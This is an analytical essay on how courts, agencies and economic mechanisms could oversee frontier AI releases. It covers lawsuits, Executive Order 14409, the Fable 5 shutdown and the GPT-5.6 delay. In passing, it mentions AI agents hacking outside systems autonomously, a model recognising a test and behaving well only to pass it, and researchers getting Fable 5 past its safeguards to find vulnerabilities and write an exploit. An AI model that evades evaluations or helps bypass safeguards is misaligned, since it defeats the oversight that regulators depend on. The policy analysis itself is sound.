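On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying systems more capable than each company's most advanced current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, according to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*.

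The plaintiffs' single claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They must therefore show that the companies' practices violate some other law or public policy. They rely mainly on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

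Federal standing rules don't bind California's courts, but a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending isn't for the lawsuit. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. They probably make this claim because of the 2023 ruling.

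The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings to show that the danger is real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which supports the claim that damages would be inadequate. There is a loose precedent for using the companies' knowledge against them. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance after they had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers.

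Lead paint differs from a misused AI model because it poisoned children without a criminal's involvement. The nonprofits cite a California law that stops AI developers from blaming harm on an AI that acted autonomously. That law helps with the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems on their own, but not with misuse, where the developer would blame a person.

The executives' warnings concern advanced AI in general, so they don't help a judge tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The plaintiffs avoid this problem by asking for a freeze on every model above the current level. In the numerical example, blocking every release is better than allowing every release only if the harm to outsiders from serious misuse is more than about 136, rather than the example's 100. To justify a freeze, the plaintiffs must therefore convince the judge that the worst harms are far larger than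 any so far.

The order would also need to define "current" models carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have more powerful models that they use only internally. If those count as current, a freeze at the current level would still allow the companies to release them.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, and by early December no answer, hearing or ruling had become public. The companies have at least one promising argument, which is that California judges may decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to do an agency's job. Deciding which AI models are too capable to build looks very much like a job for an agency.

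### Suits by states

State attorneys general can sue without having been harmed themselves, because statutes authorise them to sue for the public. On September 28 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. The judge would not have to evaluate each model, because the third party would. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Uthmeier's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

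Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* casts doubt on whether the requested order could reach beyond Florida, since the underlying law provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. The case has also been slow. Florida sued in June, OpenAI tried to move the suit to federal court, and a federal judge returned it to state court in September. The injunction request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models, but it did so three days before Florida filed the request.

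### What a judge can find out

Courts can obtain internal records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath. A company that hides or destroys evidence risks penalties, including losing the case. The plaintiff's lawyers also have a strong reason to look for any email in which an engineer warned against the release, which an official who reads only the company's safety report might never learn about.

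In California, plaintiffs can demand documents ten days after they serve the complaint, and the other side has 30 days to respond. Companies object, claim trade secrets or ask the judge to delay disclosure until after a ruling on a motion to dismiss. Hunt's first complaint failed before the court considered the evidence. Even when a company hands over documents, a confidentiality order often keeps them from the public. The ex-boyfriend's chat logs were due within four days of the judge's order, but they covered a single account.

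Discovery also produces only what somebody wrote down. If the developer never tested its model for a particular danger, there are no results to demand. A judge can appoint a neutral expert to run the test, but judges rarely do. And a company that expects its staff's warnings to appear in court has a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

An agency with investigative powers doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents in October.

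Suppose discovery lets a judge recognise half of all high-risk models and never leads the judge to block a better one. The average value in the numerical example would rise from 8.0 to 11.0 if somebody sued over every release, but only to 8.75 if somebody sued over one in four.

### When a government blocks the release

If a US agency forbids a release, the developer can usually ask a court to overturn the decision as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. The court mainly examines the agency's reasons and doesn't decide for itself whether the model is dangerous. The agency can therefore use its expertise, but it must explain its decision.

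Some orders escape most of this review. Congress exempted export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in 2026, from the usual statute on challenging agency decisions. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. When the Department of War blacklisted Anthropic, the company sued under the First and Fifth Amendments, which protect free speech and due process, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, therefore goes somewhat too far when it argues that a company has no way to challenge a block in court because the executive can impose it without publishing its reasons. But it is hard to prove that an order was unjustified without seeing the reasons for it.

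The free-speech objection applies to judges' injunctions as well as to agencies' orders. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, but they have occasionally allowed it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, because a mistaken decision to allow publication might be irreversible. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. An injunction against publishing a model's weights would become just as pointless once a foreign company published the weights of an equally capable model.

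It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech, and by early December 2026 no reported ruling had settled how the First Amendment applies to an order blocking a frontier model's release. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the argument for protecting them is weaker. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, and OpenAI already relies on that argument in the suits over shootings. The Cato Institute worries that a government could use safety powers against a model it considers "too woke". An order based on a model's tested ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one based on the views in its answers.

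### Courts compared with agencies

Outsiders can go to court even when the government leaves developers alone, as the Trump administration largely has. An agency can ignore a citizen's letter, but a judge has to rule on a lawsuit and explain the ruling, even when dismissing the case. Regulators also sometimes depend on the companies they oversee for information or future jobs, while judges don't depend on developers for either.

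Agencies are better than courts at considering the whole field. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued four developers in federal court, claiming that the developers had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). So one judge could forbid developers to coordinate a slowdown while another ordered them to stop a release. An agency could consider safety and competition together, examine models that nobody has sued over, and change its conditions as safeguards improve.

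A legislature could make courts more useful by giving them easier questions to decide. If a law required certain tests before release, a plaintiff would only need to prove that the developer hadn't done them, and the judge wouldn't have to predict what criminals will do. Legislation can also relax the standing rules. Hunt relied on a Supreme Court case in which Massachusetts challenged the government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases. The Hawaii court distinguished that case because Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge, whereas Hunt had no such law to rely on.

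## How can a regulator decide with less knowledge than the developer?

A regulator with the power to approve releases can examine every model, not only those that lead to lawsuits. But that power is of little use if the regulator can't tell which models to block.

In the numerical example, a regulator that can only ask developers how risky a model is will always be told "low risk". So it has to decide based on averages. It approves every model and gets 8.0, the same as if developers had decided alone.

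Now suppose dangerous models become more common, so that 40% of models are low risk, 20% medium risk and 40% high risk. Releasing everything is then worth 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 30 = −1, so the regulator blocks everything, which is worth 0. A fully informed decision-maker would release the low-risk and medium-risk models and achieve 11. The regulator therefore improves on the unregulated outcome by only 1, out of a possible 12.

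Even an imperfect test helps much more. Suppose a test flags 80% of high-risk models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and the regulator blocks every flagged model.

| Arrangement | Original mix (20% high risk) | Riskier mix (40% high risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Regulator knows only the averages | 8.0 | 0 |
| Regulator uses the test | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| First best | 14.0 | 11.0 |

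The test adds 3.4 with the original mix and 7.5 with the riskier one. It adds more in the riskier case because the regulator is almost undecided there, and a test helps only when it changes the decision. If the test instead flagged 40% of high-risk models and 20% of the others, following it would reduce the average for the original mix to 7.6, so the regulator should ignore it.

Someone also has to investigate possible harms. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) compares firms, which can investigate early but must divert resources from innovation to do so, with regulators, which typically assess products after they reach the market. It finds that having the regulator bear the entire burden is sometimes efficient. Frontier models probably call for a good deal of early investigation by the developer, because testing is cheap compared with the hundreds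 of millions of dollars that development costs, and because discovering a harm is useless once the weights are public. The regulator then needs some way to trust the developer's results.

### Staged release

A regulator can learn about a model by first allowing only a limited release. Financial regulators call such a controlled trial a sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. They also model AI regulation to show when such a trial leads to the best outcome.

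Let u be the value of the model to each user, N the number of people, and e the expected harm that each additional user does to each person. A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses releases the model to everybody at once if

(N + χ)·e ≤ u

Here χ (the Greek letter chi) is 1 if the harm hurts the developer as much as it hurts anyone else, and 0 if the developer escapes it. The developer ignores the other N people, so it releases the model to everybody if

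χ·e ≤ u

In a town of 1,000 people where the AI model is worth 50 to each user, the planner's limit is an expected harm of about 0.05 per person. The developer's limit is 50 if χ is 1, and it has no limit if χ is 0. The developer also uses its own estimate of e, which is assumed to be no higher than society's.

Above the limit, the planner tests the model on a small group instead of banning it, because good results would justify a full release later. A larger test is more likely to reveal the risk but does more harm in the meantime, so the best size depends on the ratio of the information's expected value to the loss from the test. This ratio is always higher for the developer because it ignores most of the test's harm and expects good results. Every developer therefore wants a larger test than the planner does.

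The optimal policy has two stages. In the first, the regulator allows full release if its own estimate of the harm is below the planner's limit. Otherwise, it allows a test with no more users than the planner would choose. In the second, it updates its estimate using the test results and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove in an appendix that the regulator can achieve the first best without knowing how optimistic each developer is. Every developer wants a larger test than the planner does, so each one tests up to the cap. In the second stage, every developer is willing to release any model that the planner would release, and the regulator forbids the release of all others.

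A tax on each user can't do the same. Suppose a test with 10,000 users would be certain to reveal the risk, and the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of users. The preferred size of the test then rises with the square of the ratio. If the planner wants 400 users, which gives a 20% chance, a developer with twice the planner's ratio wants 1,600, and one with four times the planner's ratio wants 6,400. A cap of 400 would hold both developers to the planner's preferred size. A tax that halved both ratios would bring the first developer down to 400 but leave the second at 1,600. A tax that quartered them would bring the second down to 400 but the first down to 100, which is too few.

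Guerreiro and colleagues find a tax that works, but it confiscates the developer's revenue at any size other than the right one, so it is in effect a cap. An ordinary cap has the added advantage of working on a developer too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

A trial can be worthwhile even if it often fails to reveal which kind of model is being tested. In the numerical example, suppose a trial takes up the first tenth of the model's useful life, does negligible good or harm, and has a probability q of revealing the model's kind. With the original mix, the trial is worth 0.9 × (8 + 6q), which is more than immediate approval is worth when q is above 15%. With the riskier mix, it is worth 9.9q, which is more than blocking everything is worth when q is above zero.

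A trial with a few hundred ordinary users can show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack, a random group of 400 has only a 0.4% chance of including an attacker, and a group of vetted partners has a lower chance. Guerreiro and colleagues mention hiring experts to attack the model (red-teaming), but for simplicity they analyse only trials with users. Experts matter more than ordinary users for finding misuse. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a limited release of the kind its theory predicts. That release showed what skilled defenders could do with Claude Mythos Preview, but not how well the safeguards on a later public model would hold against criminals.

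The theorem also assumes that only beliefs are private. The developer and regulator honestly disagree about a risk that neither of them knows, and neither hides facts. Guerreiro and colleagues say that if developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree otherwise, charging developers for the harm they actually cause works well. But a frontier developer may be both better informed and more optimistic than the regulator. The theorem also defines the "first best" outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If a developer is optimistic because it has better evidence, the cap may hold back a good model, and that outcome would still qualify as first best.

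Another assumption is that everyone sees the results of the trial. In practice, the developer holds the records of a hosted trial, and a regulator that receives only a summary still has to rely on the developer's word about how risky the model is. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) examines a regulator that learns something itself but doesn't know what else the firms have learnt. For such a regulator, the best protection against the worst case is a limit on use that changes only when its own beliefs change. The regulator could therefore loosen the limit after examining the trial results itself, but not merely because the developer said the trial went well.

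Finally, the developer has to be able to end the trial. If the first release is irreversible, the regulator gets only one decision under the two-stage rule. It can allow models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the others, which it could already do without the rule. The release after the trial can be irreversible, so a developer could offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. But the hosted trial would reveal little about what attackers could do after removing the safeguards, so expert testers would also need a version without them.

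### Asking several developers

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that having more competitors in an industry can leave the regulator less well informed. If one developer's word is worthless, asking several may therefore not help, even though rivals have different interests and might correct each other's claims.

In one model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, controls the existing market. If the regulator approves, every firm releases a product of random quality, and the best product takes the whole market. The firms know how good every product would be, but the regulator knows only the probabilities. Each firm can recommend approval or rejection, but nobody can check its reasons. The regulator wants the winning product to be good and especially wants to avoid one that falls below a minimum standard.

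The other firms, called entrants, currently earn nothing, so an entrant recommends approval whenever it would win the new market, even with a harmful product. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from an entrant's support. The incumbent has profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a better product than its current one. The regulator can trust that recommendation, but the incumbent never recommends a good technology that would let a rival take its place.

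If the incumbent is the only firm, its advice leads to the first-best outcome. Each additional firm makes the incumbent less likely to win, and so less likely to recommend approval. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of developing something better than the existing product, and the regulator approves only when the incumbent recommends it. With n firms, the chance of approval is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Number of firms | Chance that at least one has a better product | Chance that the regulator approves |
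|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With ten firms, a better product almost certainly exists, but the regulator approves only one time in ten. Once enough firms compete, a regulator that is less afraid of harm will decide that they are bound to produce something good, and will approve unless it hears bad news. More competition then leads it to approve some harmful technologies, because any entrant that expects to win will recommend approval, and this prevents the regulator from learning anything from the incumbent's opposition.

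Callander and Li use FM radio as a historical example. In the 1930s the dominant radio company, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing AM stations and with early television. The regulator could not test these claims, and its restrictions kept FM, the better technology, from wide use for more than a decade.

The paper offers several remedies. The regulator could give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology, so that the incumbent would sometimes gain from recommending it even though a rival would win later. It could allow the incumbent to buy the firm with the best product. Or it could open the existing market to more competitors, since whichever firm wins there has something to lose and becomes credible. The first two remedies would give the incumbent more market power in exchange for information, which would be a serious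 drawback in AI, where few companies can build frontier models.

Callander and Li limit their argument to innovations that are hard to reverse and can't be tried on a small scale, and about which firms can't provide hard evidence. They give AI as a leading example, but frontier models fit only partly, because developers can try a hosted model with a few customers and government testers can measure its hacking ability. The argument applies better to questions that no test can settle, such as how a new capability would affect crime over several years.

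It also depends on firms keeping quiet when they have nothing to gain. With three or more firms, another possible outcome is that they all tell the truth and the regulator ignores any single firm that disagrees with the rest. Callander and Li set this outcome aside because they assume firms won't lobby for decisions that bring them no benefit. That assumption seems reasonable for companies, but perhaps less so for their employees. More than 1,100 of them signed a public letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

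A bigger problem with applying the model to misuse is that it equates a firm's profit with the quality of its product. In the model, a harmful product is a poor one that earns little, so a monopolist can be trusted to advise against it. Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce profit in this way. In the numerical example, even a sole developer would recommend releasing the high-risk AI model, so removing competitors would not make its advice about misuse more credible.

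A regulator should be wary when an established company warns about a newcomer's model, because the warning may protect the company's market more than the public. Rivals are more useful when they supply evidence that the regulator can check. For example, every developer would profit from revealing an attack that gets past a competitor's safeguards, and the regulator could try the attack itself.

### Making dangerous models unprofitable to submit

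A test can do more than sort the models that developers submit. It can also discourage developers from submitting dangerous ones.

The test in the numerical example passes 90% of low-risk and medium-risk models and 20% of high-risk ones. Suppose the regulator also charges a non-refundable application fee of 3. A developer with a low-risk or medium-risk model has a 90% chance of a profit of 10, so it expects to earn 9 before the fee and applies. A developer with a high-risk model expects to earn only 2, so it doesn't apply. Any fee between 2 and 9 would have the same effect. The regulator can use what developers know about their models' risk without having to obtain that information. The average value rises from 11.4 to 12.6 with the original mix of models and from 7.5 to 9.9 with the riskier mix. The fee is a transfer, so it doesn't count toward these values.

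Once the fee has kept high-risk models away, every model submitted deserves approval, including the 10% that fail the test. The regulator must still reject the models that fail, because if it approved them, developers would soon submit high-risk models too. The fee must also apply to each attempt. If a developer could pay once and take the test five times, with independent results, a high-risk model would have a 67% chance of passing at least once, which would make the fee well worth paying.

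Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when such a scheme is possible. In their model, a company that wants to offer an AI system pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much the company may earn for each possible test result, up to a ceiling. The regulator sees how the system behaves but not how it works inside. It wants every company to expect a loss if its system breaks the rules and a profit if its system meets them. Each system tends to produce a certain pattern of test results, such as how often it refuses each type of request. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve its aim if, and only if, the set of failing patterns is closed and convex.

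A set of failing patterns is convex if every mixture of them also fails. Suppose a regulator requires models to refuse more than 80% of requests for help with hacking and more than 80% of requests for help with fraud. Model A refuses every hacking request but only 70% of fraud requests, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. But if a company sends each request to A or B with equal probability, the combined system refuses 85% of each type and passes, although neither model has become safer.

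No choice of licence solves the problem. Under any licence, the mixed system's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. A single well-built model that refuses 85% of both types produces the same evidence as the mixture. It therefore can't recover the fee, and its developer stays away even though the model meets the rules. The regulator must either make it profitable to submit A or B, or drive away a model it wanted to keep.

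This problem arises because a model must pass every item on a checklist. If two models both refuse too few hacking requests, a mixture of them also refuses too few. But if the two models fail different items, a mixture of them can pass the whole list. The more separate dangers a regulator lists, the more ways there are for this to happen.

A closed set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the line must count as failing. Suppose the rule were "at least 80%" instead of "more than 80%". Models that refuse 79%, 79.9% and 79.99% of requests would all have expected earnings of zero or less. Expected earnings change smoothly with the refusal rate, so the same would be true of a model at exactly 80%, even though it would meet the rule. In practice, this is a much smaller problem than the checklist.

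The regulator can repair the checklist by treating every mixture of failing models as failing. In the example, the two refusal rates would have to add up to more than 180%. A model with rates of 95% and 90% would still pass, but the rule would reject some acceptable models, such as the well-built one with 85% for both. The regulator could instead set one threshold for a weighted average of the two rates. This also prevents companies from gaming the rule with mixtures, but it lets a model make up for weak protection against hacking with strong protection against fraud, and attackers would then choose hacking. A regulator with access to the system's internals could test A and B separately, which is a reason to demand more than the outputs.

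Singh and colleagues tried these ideas on small problems. In a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results, a regulator that checked for each pattern separately licensed a company that mixed all three, while one that also forbade mixtures did not. In another experiment, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from waterbirds. One relied heavily on whether the background showed land or water, which the regulator wanted to prevent. With an entry fee of 15 and a ceiling of 250, that classifier's licence never earned back the fee, while the licence of the classifier that relied less on the background grew to the ceiling as test results accumulated.

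The scheme would be harder to apply to frontier models because it relies on developers knowing how their models will do in the test. A developer that was too optimistic about a high-risk model would pay the fee, and the model would pass one time in five. The fee also has to reflect the test's true error rate. If a high-risk model can recognise the test and behave well enough to pass 60% of the time, the fee in the example has to be above 6, which is more than half of the developer's profit. A regulator that did not know about this behaviour would set the fee too low.

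### What regulators get blamed for

So far we have assumed that the regulator wants only the best outcome for society. Real officials also care about their reputations, budgets and careers, and the public notices some mistakes more than others.

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give examples of both kinds of mistake from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the drug. Critics blamed the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a heart drug, for more than 10,000 American deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting caution that this estimate was not based on a rigorous method. Investigators could look for patients who had taken Vioxx, but they had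 no way to identify the patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved.

*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that expects critics to compare its decision with the best one once the truth is known. The regulator doesn't know how likely each kind of product is, so it tries to limit the worst criticism it could face. It can approve a product partially, for instance in some markets only or after a delay. In the numerical example, the worst mistakes are fully approving a high-risk model, which brings blame of 30, and blocking a low-risk one, which brings blame of 25. If the regulator approves the model for a share y of the market, it faces blame of 30y if the model is high-risk and 25(1 − y) if it is low-risk. The larger of these is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when y is about 45%.

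This compromise protects the regulator but not society. With the original mix, releasing every model to 45% of the market is worth 3.6 on average, compared with 8.0 for full approval. If critics counted visible harm double, the regulator would release each model to only 29% of the market, for an average of 2.4. The regulator learns nothing from the restriction, because in Malladi's model the truth is revealed at the same time whatever it decides. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this restriction from the staged release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Malladi notes that some financial regulators have promoted sandboxes even where they learnt little from them. A useful check would be to ask an AI regulator, before a trial starts, which results would lead it to approve the model and which would lead it to order a withdrawal.

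An AI regulator could mistakenly approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one, and it isn't obvious which mistake it would fear more. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1973 that drug regulators worry only about mistaken approvals. Daniel Carpenter later replied that patient groups had made mistaken rejections visible too. Delaying a frontier model would draw complaints from wealthy developers, millions of customers, and politicians who worry about falling behind China. A regulator might therefore be too lenient until the first disaster and too strict afterwards.

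Supervising the regulator helps only partly. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency whose overseer can veto new rules but sees only some of the work behind them. Oversight can improve the rules, but the agency spends too much effort on what the overseer can see and too little on the rest. An AI regulator might run dozens of standard tests and publish a long report on each, while neglecting the slower search for attacks nobody has thought of.

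### Capture, and what developers choose to submit

Regulators that depend on companies for information or future jobs may come to serve those companies, which economists call capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish weak capture, which distorts decisions, from strong capture, which distorts them so badly that society would be better off with no regulator.

In the numerical example, a regulator that approves every model developers submit yields an average value to society of 8.0, the same as no regulator, though customers and courts may trust its approval too much. A regulator that blocks all of an established developer's rivals to protect that developer could do more damage, because society loses an average of 8.0 for each blocked model if nobody else offers an equivalent. But a decision that helps a large company doesn't prove that the company has captured the regulator. In Callander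 and Li's model, the incumbent benefits from regulation even when the regulator cares only about the public, because the incumbent is the only firm whose advice the regulator can believe.

Developers influence a regulator's mistakes by choosing which products to submit and when. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product's quality than the regulator does, but neither is certain of it. The firm can submit the product, run another experiment that everyone can observe, or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only accept or reject. Firms with the most favorable private information and early results tend to submit first, while others give up or keep experimenting to improve their record. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard, so the products it approves are often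 barely good enough.

A firm's size affects how the regulator interprets the length of its testing. A small firm may have submitted early because it couldn't afford more experiments, so the regulator is suspicious and rejects more of its products, including good ones. A large firm could easily have run more experiments, so its early submission suggests confidence, and the regulator approves more readily and makes more mistaken approvals. The pattern reverses after long testing. A small firm that has paid for many experiments must believe in its product, while a large firm's delay suggests that its early results were not good enough. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for this reversal in about 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs, although such data can't prove the cause.

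Frontier models usually come from large developers and are tested only briefly, and these are the conditions under which Carpenter and Ting's model predicts the most mistaken approvals. A regulator that gives OpenAI or Google the benefit of the doubt after two weeks of tests would make the mistake they describe. It could instead require the same minimum amount of testing from every developer, so that an early submission no longer counts as a sign of quality.

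Approval rules also affect which models a regulator sees. If the regulator reviews only public releases, a developer that expects a refusal can keep the model for its own use, as Anthropic planned to do with its "Model 2" when no rule required approval. The models the regulator reviewed would then be safer on average than all the models that exist, and judging the dangers of AI from them would lead it to underestimate those dangers. Meanwhile, a company could be using the riskiest models to build the next ones.

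## What has happened when governments controlled releases?

When the US government began to intervene in releases of frontier AI models in June 2026, it had neither the defined powers nor the known standard that regulators have in economic models. Over the next two months it invited developers to submit models for review, forced one company to switch off two models, persuaded another to delay a launch, and wrote a review procedure that it kept secret.

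### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order tells officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can decide whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and whether to work with officials to choose those partners.

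Trump had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier because of concerns about innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was that the earlier version gave the government 90 days.

That difference matters a lot for products that quickly become obsolete. Suppose the model in the numerical example earns its value evenly over 150 days, after which a better one replaces it, and a review uses up some of those days. If the review reveals the model's kind with probability q, reviewing first is worth (8 + 6q) times the share of the 150 days that remains, compared with 8 for immediate release.

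| Length of delay | Share of the model's value lost | How often the review must reveal the model's kind to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 13% | 19% of the time |
| 30 days | 20% | 33% of the time |
| 90 days | 60% | Not worthwhile even if it always does |

The review delays release less if it runs while the developer is still doing its own tests. If dangerous models were so common that an uninformed regulator would block every release, even a 90-day review would be better than none.

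Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, which is narrower than the ban on licensing that officials often describe. The order's general provisions preserve departments' existing powers under other laws. They also give developers no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue if a review overran its 30 days. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

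### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners defending their own software. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US and British government testers, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

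Officials then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

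On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a government licence. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and that the letter didn't mention hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

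The department relied on export-control law, which lets it tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented, because laws about transferring sensitive technology had not previously covered the mere use of an AI model. Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned it in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The rule the department had apparently used concerns foreign military intelligence, so they asked what evidence there was of such a use. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice legally required before controlling an emerging technology.

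Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, testified at a hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

Export law was poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

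Comparing models also made the evidence look weaker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Given the gains, losses and proportions in the numerical example, new evidence should lead to a block only if a high-risk model is at least 2.3 times as likely as another model to produce it. A result that every model produces is equally likely from either kind, so it shouldn't change the decision.

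Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its own evidence. The Amazon finding could also have mattered because only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and a small hole in them might have been a sign of larger ones. Until officials knew, they had some reason to stop the service at once, because a company can restore a hosted model but can't undo an attack. This justifies a short shutdown better than a long one, since running the same prompts through older models probably takes days, not weeks.

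The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says the government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

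The government gained more information than safety from the episode. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. In return, Anthropic received little certainty about future controls. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter lifting the controls includes no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

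### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had intended to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It first showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and the officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with them. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model rivalled Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing but stayed below the company's own "critical" threshold. OpenAI complied with the request but objected that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as attackers.

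CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed 13 days after the preview, on July 9. OpenAI had said from the start that it expected a wider release within weeks, so outsiders can infer little from the delay about whether the tests found anything.

It isn't clear who made the decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Kessler said at his hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't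 follow the voluntary route. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models in an evening.

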